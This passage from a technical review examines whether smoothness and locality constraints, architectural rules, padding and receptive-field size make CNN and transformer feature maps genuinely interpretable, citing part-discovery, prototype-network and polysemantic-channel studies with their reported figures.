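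Transformer-based methods have moved further away from the concentration loss. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, argue that concentration forces parts into roughly square shapes. Their network hides 90% of an image's patches, fills the gaps with learned descriptions of the parts, and is trained to restore the image, which pushes part boundaries towards visible changes in appearance. The training also uses a total variation loss and an entropy loss. With 50 parts, replacing these two losses with concentration lowered NMI from 55.1 to 17.3. Removing only the entropy loss lowered it to 52.5, and removing only total variation lowered it to 14.4, so in this network concentration was scarcely better than no constraint on shape.

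But a higher NMI doesn't always mean that a network has found better parts. When Xia and colleagues trained an eight-part model without the loss that keeps different parts distinct, NMI rose from 33.5 to 55.7. They explain that the network then grouped dissimilar regions together and sometimes marked the whole object as one part.

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, make the smoothing depend on the image. Their method learns 1,024 visual concepts from a frozen DINOv2, uses up to 16 of them per image, and assigns each position to exactly one. For two neighbouring positions $u$ and $u'$, the loss is

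$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_u - z_{u'}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\left(1 - \sum_k C_{k,u}\,C_{k,u'}\right)$$

$C_{k,u}$ is the probability that position $u$ belongs to concept $k$, so the right-hand bracket is near zero if both positions clearly belong to the same concept. The exponential weakens the penalty where the backbone's features $z$ differ, which allows a boundary between, say, a bird and a branch. The method sets $\sigma^2$ to the 90th percentile of the squared differences between neighbours. Nine out of ten pairs therefore keep a weight of at least 0.61, and only unusually sharp changes are mostly exempt from the smoothing.

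In a study, 120 participants tried to pick which of four regions in a new image matched a given concept. They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ's concepts, compared with 60% and 53% for two other methods and 25% by chance. On PartImageNet, DisParQ scored 16.3% for consistency across images, compared with 2.0% for PDiscoFormer. But on birds, PDiscoFormer's parts predicted the annotated landmarks with an error of 2.87, compared with 9.36 for DisParQ's. The two methods differ in far more than smoothing. For example, PDiscoFormer is trained with class labels.

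A penalty can also make maps look tidier without assuming anything about shape. *Soft-CAM* (2025), a method for medical images, penalises the size of the values in each class's evidence map. One part of the penalty pushes weak values to zero, and the other shrinks large values without removing them. Both parts treat each cell separately, so rearranging the cells at random would leave the penalty unchanged.

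### Maps that follow the image

A convolutional network's maps already shift when the image shifts, so an equivariance loss mainly makes them more stable under rotation and rescaling. A transformer like DINOv2 also takes the position of each patch as an input, so its detectors can more easily come to depend on location in the frame, which the loss discourages. Without the loss, PDiscoFormer's error in predicting bird landmarks rose from 5.74% to 9.05%.

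The protection depends on which transformations are used. If a detector always fires at the centre of the image, rotating or rescaling the image about its centre won't reveal the problem; only shifting it will. Pardyl and colleagues shift images by at most 10% in each direction, about three cells on their 32-by-32 grid. A broad central patch shifted that far would still cover most of its original area.

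The equivariance loss compares two versions of the same photograph, so a detector can fully satisfy it while responding to the head in one photograph and the foot in the next. Van der Klis and colleagues describe equivariance as the property that makes parts consistent, and its large effect on NMI shows that the loss does help detectors follow the same part across birds. This may be because features that are stable under rotation and rescaling are also stable under changes of pose.

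Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied a related loss in a ResNet-50 that distinguishes three types of brain tumour. This loss applies to Grad-CAM maps, a kind of class activation map that uses gradients to weight the units. For image $x_i$ with transformation $T_i$ and map $g$, it is

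$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\operatorname{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\operatorname{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The numerator rewards a map that follows its image. The denominator pushes the maps of different images apart, which penalises maps that always look the same. It also penalises two maps that correctly mark tumours in the same place.

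With this loss, the strongest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of images, up from 27.2%, and the share of the map's total value inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Tests of whether the highlighted pixels influenced the prediction gave mixed results. The score improved from 0.73 to 0.78 when the highlighted pixels were restored first, but worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 when they were deleted first. A test that removed whole regions gave 0.57 with and without the loss. Akter and colleagues point out that a map can reliably follow transformations of its image and still highlight a shortcut. This is a risk in their dataset, because earlier research had predicted the tumour type from parts of the scans outside the tumour. They used a single random seed and didn't measure how well the maps followed the transformations, so the study can't show whether the loss achieved its direct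 aim.

### Which real concepts do these losses penalise?

Each assumption has exceptions among things that a network might usefully detect.

| Assumption | Losses | A real concept that incurs a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Activation forms one small patch | Spatial loss, locality, concentration | Both feet of a bird, or the body of a snake |
| Other units respond in the same place | Group loss, correlation loss | A rare marking that only one unit detects |
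| Different detectors respond to different things | Unicity, orthogonality, correlation loss | A beak and the head that contains it |
| Regions have short boundaries | Total variation | Speckles on plumage, or thin twigs |
| Similar neighbours belong together | DisParQ's smoothing | A wing folded against a back of the same colour |
| The map follows every transformation | Equivariance | A vertical edge, or a 6 as opposed to a 9 |

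The last row concerns rotation. A unit that responds only to vertical edges should stop responding when the photograph is rotated by 90 degrees, but the equivariance loss penalises it for doing so. PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer avoid most such cases by applying the loss to a few object parts instead of individual units. Concept Group Learning is less protected because it applies the spatial loss in every layer, including early ones whose units detect colours and textures that can appear anywhere.

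A network can still learn a concept that a penalty discourages, since the classification loss can outweigh the penalty. It may also divide the concept between units, such as one for each foot, or keep using the information without showing it in any map. With eight parts and the concentration loss, the transformer version of PDiscoNet identified 97.4% of flowers correctly, although its parts had an average IoU of only 13.2% with the flowers. The classifier uses only the foreground parts, so much of its information about the flowers probably came from positions outside the flowers.

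## How much of the coherence is built in rather than learned?

A training loss can only encourage coherent maps, and training still has to find weights that produce them. Some architectures produce coherent maps with almost any weights. Their maps may look as coherent before training as after, so the coherence is weak evidence about what the units have learned to detect.

### ConwayNet's neighbourhood rule

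The fixed rule that Cohen and Gilmore build into ConwayNet, modelled on the Game of Life, has no learnable parameters. For each cell of a layer's grid, the rule takes the average $m$ of the eight neighbouring cells in the layer's input, on a scale from 0 (off) to 1 (on). Two gates depend on this average. The Birth gate $B$ is highest when $m$ is 5/8, and the Survival gate $S$ when $m$ is 3/8. If the learned weights give the cell the value $z$ on the same scale, the rule replaces it with

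$$y = \frac{(1-z)\,B(m) + z\,S(m)}{(1-z)^2 + z^2}$$

Birth therefore determines whether a cell that the weights leave off turns on, and Survival determines whether a cell that the weights turn on stays on. The denominator keeps the signal from fading over many layers.

If all eight neighbours are off, both gates are below 0.01, and $y$ is at most about 0.01 whatever the weights are. So even with random weights, the rule switches off most of the background around a white digit on black, and the next layer receives a grid that already has roughly the digit's shape.

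In a fully connected network with ten hidden layers, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the rule raised the low-frequency power ratio from 0.09 to 0.96. The low starting ratio is expected because each cell in these grids is a separate unit with its own weights, whereas the cells of a convolutional map all belong to one unit. Shuffling the cells of a hidden layer along with their weights would leave the output of an ordinary fully connected network unchanged, so nothing in ordinary training favours similar values in neighbouring cells.

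The high score doesn't depend much on the choice of rule. Most of the ten rules scored between 0.54 and 0.95, with the rule that floods the grid at 0.95. The score doesn't depend on training either. On a related measure of coherence, networks with the chosen rule scored 0.95 before training and 0.92 after. Applying the rule directly to the images, without a network, gave 1.00.

Cohen and Gilmore also replaced the rule with a plain blur, which mixes each cell's value with the average of its neighbours in the layer's input. The table compares the two. Agreement is the correlation between corresponding cells in the deeper layers of networks that started from different random weights.

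| Fully connected network | Power ratio | Accuracy (%) | Agreement, untrained | Agreement, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 98.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With the rule | 0.94 | 96.2 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| With a 50% blur | 0.13 | 98.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| With a 90% blur | 0.97 | 98.1 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

A strong blur makes the maps slightly smoother than the rule does and reduces accuracy less. Blurring the layer's output instead of mixing in its input gave 0.94 with no loss of accuracy.

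The agreement columns show an effect of training that a smoothness score can't detect. With the strong blur, different networks have similar maps before training, because each layer is largely a blurred copy of the one below. With the rule, the maps start out almost unrelated and become similar during training, so training does contribute something to ConwayNet's maps.

### Does the network rely on the object its maps highlight?

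Cohen and Gilmore also examined saliency, which is how much the correct class's score changes when a pixel changes slightly. In ConwayNet, saliency is concentrated on the digit. The last two columns of the table give the average saliency of a pixel on the digit divided by that of a pixel off it. To test whether the network relies on the digit, they replaced the digit's pixels with random noise and measured accuracy, then did the same with an equal number of background pixels. The convolutional network in this test has only two convolutional layers.

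| Network | Accuracy (%) | Digit noised | Background noised | Saliency ratio, trained | Saliency ratio, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with the rule | 98.8 | 60.5 | 96.3 | 13 | 8 |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 99.0 | 74.4 | 67.0 | 3 | 12 |
| Fully connected, with the rule | 96.5 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 5 | 2 |
| Fully connected, ordinary | 98.4 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 2 | 1 |

The convolutional network with the rule relies on the digit. Noise on the digit lowers its performance by 38 points, while noise in the background lowers it by less than 3. The ordinary convolutional network's performance drops more with noise in the background.

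The fully connected network's saliency maps are misleading. With the rule, its saliency is more concentrated on the digit than in the ordinary version, but background noise reduces its accuracy more than noise on the digit does. The ordinary version depends slightly more on the digit.

The gradient can travel from the output to the image through the learned weights or through the gates, which contain no weights. When Cohen and Gilmore blocked the route through the gates, the fully connected network's gradient fell from about $10^{-2}$ per pixel to the level of rounding error. Its saliency maps therefore show where the fixed gates are sensitive, which is near the strokes of any digit.

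In the convolutional network, blocking the gates raised the saliency ratio from 13 to 19, and Cohen and Gilmore conclude that the localisation comes from the learned weights. But the rule also scales the gradient that passes through the weights, by $S(m) - B(m)$. They measured this factor on the images without a network and found it 8.5 times as large on the strokes as off them. That is close to the ratio of 8 in the untrained network, so much of the localisation probably comes from the rule even when the gradient passes through the weights. Training then increases the ratio, whereas in the ordinary network it reduces the ratio from 12 to 3.

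These results may not carry over to photographs. In MNIST, the object is whatever isn't black, so a rule that responds to brightness will find it. Cohen and Gilmore got similar saliency maps on other small images of clothing and characters, including coloured versions with a uniform background. But when they put an ordinary convolution before the first rule, so that the rule no longer received the image directly, the localisation disappeared. They couldn't score localisation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, because the dataset has no object outlines.

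The effect on accuracy also varies. The rule lowers the convolutional network's accuracy by about a point on digits and three to four on clothing, and the fully connected network's by up to five. It raised the accuracy of a deeper residual network on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points.

### Maps that equal a class map by construction

Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, build a different property into the architecture. They want people to be able to read a network's raw maps as evidence for a class. In their Feature-Align CNN, each unit in the last layer belongs to one class, and the score of class $c$ is the average activation of its $R$ units over all $Z$ positions:

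$$Y^c = \frac{1}{RZ}\sum_{k \in c}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)$$

Most networks instead learn a weight for every pair of unit and class. Grad-CAM, the method that weights units by their gradients, computes

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k\Big)$$

where $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map of unit $k$. In the Feature-Align CNN, this gradient is the same constant for every unit of class $c$ and zero for all other units. The activations are never negative, so the ReLU has no effect. Apart from a constant factor, the Grad-CAM map is therefore just the average of the class's own maps.

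Farvardin and Chapman report a correlation of 1.0 between the averaged maps and Grad-CAM, but the proof relies only on how the network computes its scores, so it would hold equally for random weights. The agreement saves computation, since one pass through the network yields a map for every class, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned to use the relevant parts of the image.

By design, raising a unit's activation raises the score of its own class by the same amount at every position. The design does not determine what activates the unit. On the larger datasets, each class has about six units, and only their average has to resemble a class map. Suppose two "stork" units have the values 4 and 0 at the bird's head, and 0 and 4 at its legs. Their average is 2 in both places. It would also be 2 if both units had the value 2 in both places, or if their values were swapped at random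 from one photograph to the next.

The maps also change little from layer to layer, again by design. Layer $L$ computes

$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{L}\Big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh F(X_{L-1})\right)$$

where $F$ is the learned part. In layer 24, the last one, the learned part can shift a value by at most 1/24, apart from the slight shrinking of the old value. The gradual change is guaranteed, but its direction is learned. In a photograph of a stork, the early maps for that class respond to the grass, and the response fades after layer 9.

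Removing pixels in the order given by the averaged maps had a more favourable effect on accuracy than removing them at random, which is better evidence for the maps. Methods that repeatedly cover parts of the image did better when only a few pixels were removed. They can also show evidence against a class, such as a rubbish bin next to a shipping crate, while the Feature-Align CNN's maps show only evidence in favour.

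The architecture loses little accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 81.8%, compared with 77.0% for the same network without its special layers and 83.4% for a ResNet-18 trained with a stronger procedure.

### Coherence in ordinary networks

Ordinary convolutional networks also produce some coherence without learning it. The random ResNet-50 that located birds almost as well as a trained one did so on ImageNet too, where Cao and Wu found that it located 48.2% of objects, compared with 51.9% for the trained network and 38.8% for a box around the whole image. Much of the random network's localisation depends on the activation function, since replacing ReLU with a sigmoid nearly halved its success on birds, to 22.6%, not far above the result for a whole-image box.

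Training matters for class activation maps, which weight the units' maps by the classifier's weights instead of adding them up equally. With this weighting, Cao and Wu found that the trained network located 50.0% of birds and the random one 26.0%. A random network can separate a textured object from a plain background, but it has no useful information about which units count towards "sparrow".

Enlarging a map also inflates its smoothness score, so a score measured on the enlarged map mostly reflects the interpolation. ResNet-50's last maps have 7 by 7 cells. If the cells contained pure noise, the low-frequency power ratio would be about 0.08. After bilinear enlargement to 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio for the same noise would be about 0.99, because the values would change gradually over 32 pixels from one cell to the next.

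Less obviously, padding can make a filter respond differently at the borders of a uniform map. A 3-by-3 filter centred on a border cell extends beyond the map, so most networks surround the map with zeros. Suppose every cell in the map and every weight in the filter is 1. The response is then 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, made such frames visible by giving a traffic-light detector a blank image. The first layer's maps were uniform, and the second layer's were uniform except for a border one cell wide. The border thickened with depth, and from about the eighth layer, lines spread into the interior. The same lines appeared in maps of real street scenes. They created a blind spot where the detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7%. Moving the scene slightly up or down restored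 a high score.

Zero padding can also be lopsided. When a ResNet processes images of 224 by 224 pixels, the layers that halve the grid use the zeros only on the left and top. Alsallakh and colleagues found that several layers had learned lopsided filters as a result. Training with images of 225 by 225 pixels, which makes the padding symmetric, largely removed the asymmetry in the filters and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%. VGG networks avoid this problem because they halve the grid by pooling without padding.

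Some units respond distinctively to the padding at the image border. *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) compared each unit's activations along the four borders with its strongest and weakest activations elsewhere. By the paper's criterion, 81 units in ResNet-50 were of this kind, or 2.0% of those tested. The share was 2.7% in MobileNetV3 and 1.7% in GoogLeNet. About three quarters of these units responded to a single side, and some also treated corners differently. A unit that fires strongly in one corner has a compact map in the same place whatever the photograph shows. The Inception V3 units mentioned in the discussion of selection, whose activation gathers at the image border, may also be of this kind.

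### Controls for a claim that coherence is learned

The most basic control, as for selected units, is an untrained network scored with the same procedure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that an effect can be large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. The control needs several untrained networks, because scores vary with the random weights. If training made no difference, a trained network would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of 19 untrained ones.

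The random weights should come from the distribution that the trained network started with. Switching to another common initialisation method lowered the share of birds that Cao and Wu's random ResNet-50 located by about nine percentage points. Researchers can also find out where the coherence arises by randomising only one block of layers, and when it arises by scoring copies of the network saved during training.

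Testing whether a complicated rule does more than smooth the maps requires comparing it with a plain blur of similar strength in a network trained the same way, not just with an untrained network. In Cohen and Gilmore's convolutional network, the rule raised accuracy on noisy images from 76.4% to 91.7%, and a strong blur of the layer's input reached 90.9%, so most of the resistance to noise doesn't require the rule. The concentrated saliency does seem to require it, since networks with a blurred input had saliency ratios of only 2 to 3, compared with 13 for the network with the rule.

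The remaining control is to remove whatever enforces the coherence and score the maps again. This is unnecessary for a training loss, which can affect the maps only through the learned weights, but a mask or fixed rule still acts on every new image. The ablation of the interpretable CNN's masks showed how much such a component can contribute. Switching the component off at test time may break a network whose later layers depend on it, but researchers can leave it on and score each layer's values just before it acts. In ConwayNet, that means measuring $z$ instead of $y$.

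The same idea applies to padding. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues filled the border with mirrored values instead of zeros, without retraining the network, the border responses of the units they examined disappeared. A response to a bird's head in the middle of the photograph should remain after that change.

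## Does a map show which pixels a unit responds to?

Suppose these controls show that training produced a unit's map and that the map has one compact patch on the bird's head. The patch shows which grid cells have high values, but not which pixels caused them, because each cell of a late map depends on a region of the image far larger than the patch people see in the overlay.

### How large a region can affect one cell?

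The table breaks down the 196-pixel receptive field of VGG-16's last 14-by-14 maps, based on the 3-by-3 filters in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the network. The receptive field starts as a single pixel. Each filter widens it by two cells of the filter's input grid, and each 2-by-2 pooling step widens it by one. Pooling also doubles the distance between cells, so the same filter adds more pixels in later layers.

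| Layers | Distance between cells (pixels) | Pixels added | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutions, pooling | 1 | 2 + 2 + 1 | 6 |
| 2 convolutions, pooling | 2 | 4 + 4 + 2 | 16 |
| 3 convolutions, pooling | 4 | 8 + 8 + 8 + 4 | 44 |
| 3 convolutions, pooling | 8 | 16 + 16 + 16 + 8 | 100 |
| 3 convolutions | 16 | 32 + 32 + 32 | 196 |

Each cell of these maps stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels, but its receptive field has 150 times that area. The receptive field of a cell near the middle covers 77% of the photograph. A corner cell's field extends past the border but still covers 22%.

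In VGG-16, a cell's enlarged patch in the overlay does at least have the same centre as the cell's receptive field, according to the formulas in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. This isn't true of every network, since branches with different padding can have receptive fields with different centres.

Fields this large also overlap heavily. A pixel in the middle of the photograph lies in the receptive fields of 144 of the 196 cells, so a small change there can alter much of the map. In *Making Deep Heatmaps Robust to Partial Occlusions for 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2018), covering part of an object with a striped triangle changed more than 20% of a standard convolutional network's last feature map.

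### Which pixels have the most influence?

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li et al., 2016) measures each pixel's influence on a cell by the gradient, which is how much the cell's value changes when the pixel changes slightly. Central pixels have more influence because they have more paths to the cell. For example, in a one-dimensional network with four layers of filters two cells wide, five pixels affect each output cell, through 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths respectively.

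With more layers, these numbers approach a bell curve. For $n$ layers of filters $k$ cells wide, with a stride of 1 and equal weights, the standard deviation of the curve is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

while the full width of the receptive field is $n(k-1)+1$. Going from 20 to 80 layers of 3-by-3 filters widens the receptive field from 41 to 161 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles, from 3.7 to 7.3. The same calculation for VGG-16, with pooling treated as averaging, gives a standard deviation of about 26 pixels. About 95% of the influence along each axis would then come from the central 106 pixels. That is roughly half the width of the receptive field, but still more than three times the width of the 32-pixel patch in the overlay.

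The derivation assumes a linear network, but Luo and colleagues also found nearly bell-shaped influence in random networks with ReLU. Training can widen the effective receptive field. In a network for labelling street scenes with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, the diameter of the effective field grew from about 100 pixels before training to about 150 afterwards.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, estimated the region that trained units respond to by covering small parts of images. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, placing a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels in a different position in every copy. They recorded how much each patch changed the activation, centred the results on the unit's strongest position, and averaged them over the images. In a network with AlexNet's architecture,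 trained to recognise scenes, the region was 17.8 pixels wide after the first pooling step, almost the theoretical 19. After the last pooling step, it was 72 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical 195.

This method doesn't need access to the weights, but it requires a lot of computation. With 20 images per unit, a layer of 256 units would need up to 25.6 million passes through the network. It can also miss pixels that matter. If either the eye or the beak is enough to trigger a unit, covering only one of them barely changes the unit's activation, so neither seems important.

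### What happens when pixels outside the highlighted box change?

A small average influence doesn't rule out a large effect in one photograph. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this on part-prototype networks such as ProtoPNet. For each test photograph of a bird, they chose the prototype with the highest activation and drew a box around the highest 10% of values in its enlarged map. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps that each aimed to lower the activation. If the activation depended only on the pixels in the box, these changes wouldn't affect it.

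They also tried a remedy with two components. Masking augmentation covers random rectangles in the training images. An alignment loss compares the similarity map $s$ of the full image with the map $\bar{s}$ of the same image after everything outside the highlighted area has gone black:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert s - \bar{s}\rVert_2$$

The table shows results for four networks built on ResNet-34. Box change is 100% minus the average IoU between the boxes before and after the attack. The remedy columns use the best variant for each network, which for TesNet was masking augmentation alone.

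| Network | Box change (%) | With remedy | Fall in activation (%) | With remedy | Accuracy lost without remedy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 30.0 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 20.7 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 12.1 |

All four networks depended on pixels outside the box. ProtoPool's similarity function is intended to produce well-localised maps, yet its boxes moved the most, and the remedy hardly helped. The falls in activation are harder to compare between networks because each computes similarity differently. TesNet's activation fell by only 3.4%, but its accuracy dropped by almost six points.

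The attack searches for the most damaging change, so a different lawn or sky would probably affect the activation less. The effect also seems to depend on the size of the receptive field. ProtoPNet's activation fell by 23.7% with ResNet-34 and by 7.0% with VGG-16, a difference Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG's narrower field.

Masking augmentation adds almost no training time. On its own, it reduced ProtoPNet's fall in activation to 5.0% and raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. The alignment loss adds about 40% to training time because each image passes through the network twice. Neither component shrinks the receptive field, so surrounding pixels can still affect the map, and each newly trained network needs its own test.

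### Tracing a response back to its pixels

An enlarged map can also make a network look worse than it is. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) compares enlargement with two methods that trace the highest similarity score back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) divides the score among the cells of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the image.

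To test the methods, they blackened the pixels that each method ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity remained. Blackening the pixels that a good method finds lowers the similarity a lot. The next table gives the average share of similarity remaining for test photographs of birds, using ResNet-50. The last row gives the share of ProtoTree's highlighted patches that had less than 5% of their area on the bird.

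| | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, similarity remaining | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree, similarity remaining | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, patches on background | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% | not reported |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map was barely better than random. Half of the comparisons appeared to involve branches and sky, when nearly all of them involved the bird. An auditor relying on the map would have reported a bias that the network mostly didn't have. ProtoPNet's enlarged maps were much better, probably because its photographs were cropped to the bird, which left less background to highlight by mistake.

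The deletion test also gives a rough size for the region that matters. For ProtoPNet's prototypes with ResNet-50, blackening less than 2% of the image (about 1,000 pixels, the area of a 32-by-32 square) in PRP's order removed over 80% of the similarity. ProtoTree needed about 7%. Removing these pixels is enough to eliminate most of the response, but others may still affect it. Xu-Darme and colleagues limited the main test to 2% of the image because blackened pixels are unlike anything in the training photographs.

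Tracing takes much less computation than covering thousands of patches. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the paper, reports that PRP took about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies per image. But PRP needs special rules for different kinds of layers, and neither method guarantees that the pixels it leaves out are irrelevant.

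### Networks with smaller receptive fields

Building the network so that distant pixels can't affect a cell gives a stronger guarantee. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 so that each feature depends on only 33 by 33 pixels. The network classifies an image by which features occur, regardless of their arrangement. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With features of 17 by 17 pixels, it still matched AlexNet's accuracy. However, a unit can't detect anything that requires a wider view, such as a head that spans 60 pixels.

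In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out that in most earlier part-prototype networks, every cell of the last map depends on the whole image. Their network, PixPNet, takes its maps from earlier layers or shallower networks. To draw a map, it gives each cell's similarity score to every pixel in that cell's receptive field, instead of enlarging the grid. Where receptive fields overlap, each pixel gets the highest of the overlapping scores.

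To compare the two ways of drawing the map, they started with an image of random noise and restored the real pixels in order of their value on each map. The last two columns show how much of the image they had to restore to recover the original similarity.

| Network, cut off after | Average share of image that can affect a cell | Accuracy on birds | Restored, PixPNet's drawing | Restored, enlarged map |
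|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

PixPNet's drawing located the relevant pixels better in every case. PRP did poorly on this test. With a shortened ResNet-50, it needed the whole image, while PixPNet's drawing needed 72.8% of it, so PRP's advantage in the deletion test may not carry over to other networks and tests.

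Narrowing the receptive field to about a tenth of the image lowers accuracy by almost five points. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises object parts, but this is hard to accept for the versions in which half of the image or more can affect a cell. An accurate drawing of the region that can affect such a cell is a large rectangle, which gives little information about parts.

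The drawing method also affects the consistency score, the share of prototypes that pass the 80% test. For the same trained network, a VGG-16 cut off after the fifth pooling step, the score was 69.5% with PixPNet's drawing method and 44.1% with the enlarged map. Some differences between published consistency scores may therefore come from the drawing method.

More recent networks use both ideas. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) shows the full receptive field of each prototype, while *ProtoMask* (2025) uses segmentation masks to restrict each prototype to a small piece of the image. With masks, the network can stay deep, but a poor segmentation can cut off part of the object.

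### Can a coherence loss narrow the region?

The template loss, the spatial loss, concentration and total variation depend only on the values in a map. They don't change filter sizes or strides, so each cell of VGG-16's last map can still depend on 196 by 196 pixels. If the extra layer in the interpretable CNN has 3 by 3 filters, it widens this to 228 by 228 pixels, which is larger than the whole photograph. A unit's map can therefore show a perfect patch on the bird's head even when its activation depends partly on the grass.

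Some of these losses may even make units depend on more of the image. Suppose a unit responds to both of a bird's feet, and the loss penalises the second peak. To respond to only one foot, the unit has to distinguish two nearly identical feet, and the most useful information for that is in their surroundings.

PDiscoFormer, which is trained with total variation, provides a direct test. Attention in its transformer backbone can bring information from the whole image into every patch's features. When Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, replaced each discovered part with the image's mean colour, an average of 66% of the evidence the network attributed to that part remained. When they processed each part without the rest of the image, accuracy on birds fell from 88.8% to 55.9%. Retraining the last layers under this restriction raised it to 85.1%, so the parts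 contained most of the necessary information, but the original network had learned to rely on their surroundings.

Among the existing networks tested, one by Zhu and colleagues had the highest consistency, 63.0, but still kept 86% of a part's evidence after the part was gone.

Tomczyk and colleagues built IsoPartFormer, a network that processes each part separately and lets parts interact only in pairs, each with its own score. It kept 5.9% of the evidence, compared with 86.0% for the same network with ordinary attention. Both versions used the same parts and scoring, so the difference comes from attention. IsoPartFormer's consistency was 67.8, and separating the parts lowered accuracy on birds from 92.6% to 91.9%. With six parts, the network has to process each part and up to 15 pairs per photograph. The separation is guaranteed only after the parts have been chosen, because the features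 that determine their boundaries still come from a larger view of the image.

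## Does a coherent map mean that the unit detects one thing?

Even a patch that marks exactly the pixels that matter shows what a unit responds to in only one photograph. The unit can respond to one small thing in that photograph and to something unrelated in the next, and all of its maps will still be compact. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a unit, channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which responds strongly to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. The paper doesn't score the channel's maps for compactness, but responding to both things shouldn't make them more spread out, because few photographs contain both.

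### A unit for clocks and cauliflowers

To find such units, Hesse and colleagues trace what drives them. They start with units that matter to more than one class. For each unit $i$, they multiply every value $a_i$ in its map by the gradient of the class score $y$ with respect to that value, and add up the products:

$$A_i = \sum_{\text{positions}} a_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

A unit is relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total contribution in at least 75% of the class's training images.

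A unit that is relevant to two classes may still detect one thing, such as a feature that several breeds of dog share. To check whether it does, Hesse and colleagues apply the same formula one layer down, with the unit's own total activation as $y$. This gives a list of each earlier unit's contribution, which they average over the images of each class. If the lists for two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5, they call the unit polysemantic.

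Suppose three earlier units contribute 4, 3 and 0 on clocks, and 0, 3 and 4 on cauliflowers. The cosine similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. For channel 1660 it is 0.47, just below the cutoff of 0.5. Hesse and colleagues chose this cutoff using WordNet, a database of word meanings, in which almost all pairs of classes below the cutoff were far apart.

A filter in a late layer can respond to unrelated things, even though it applies the same weights at every position. It has weights for hundreds of earlier maps, and a clock and a cauliflower can match different subsets of these weights.

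Hesse and colleagues use this to split the unit. In the example, a new clock unit keeps the weights from the first two earlier units, and a new cauliflower unit keeps those from the last two. A third, residual unit keeps only the weights the other two share. The network adds the clock and cauliflower units and subtracts the residual, so the shared weights count once. On a clock, this gives 7 + 3 − 3 = 7, the same as before, and the network's predictions don't change.

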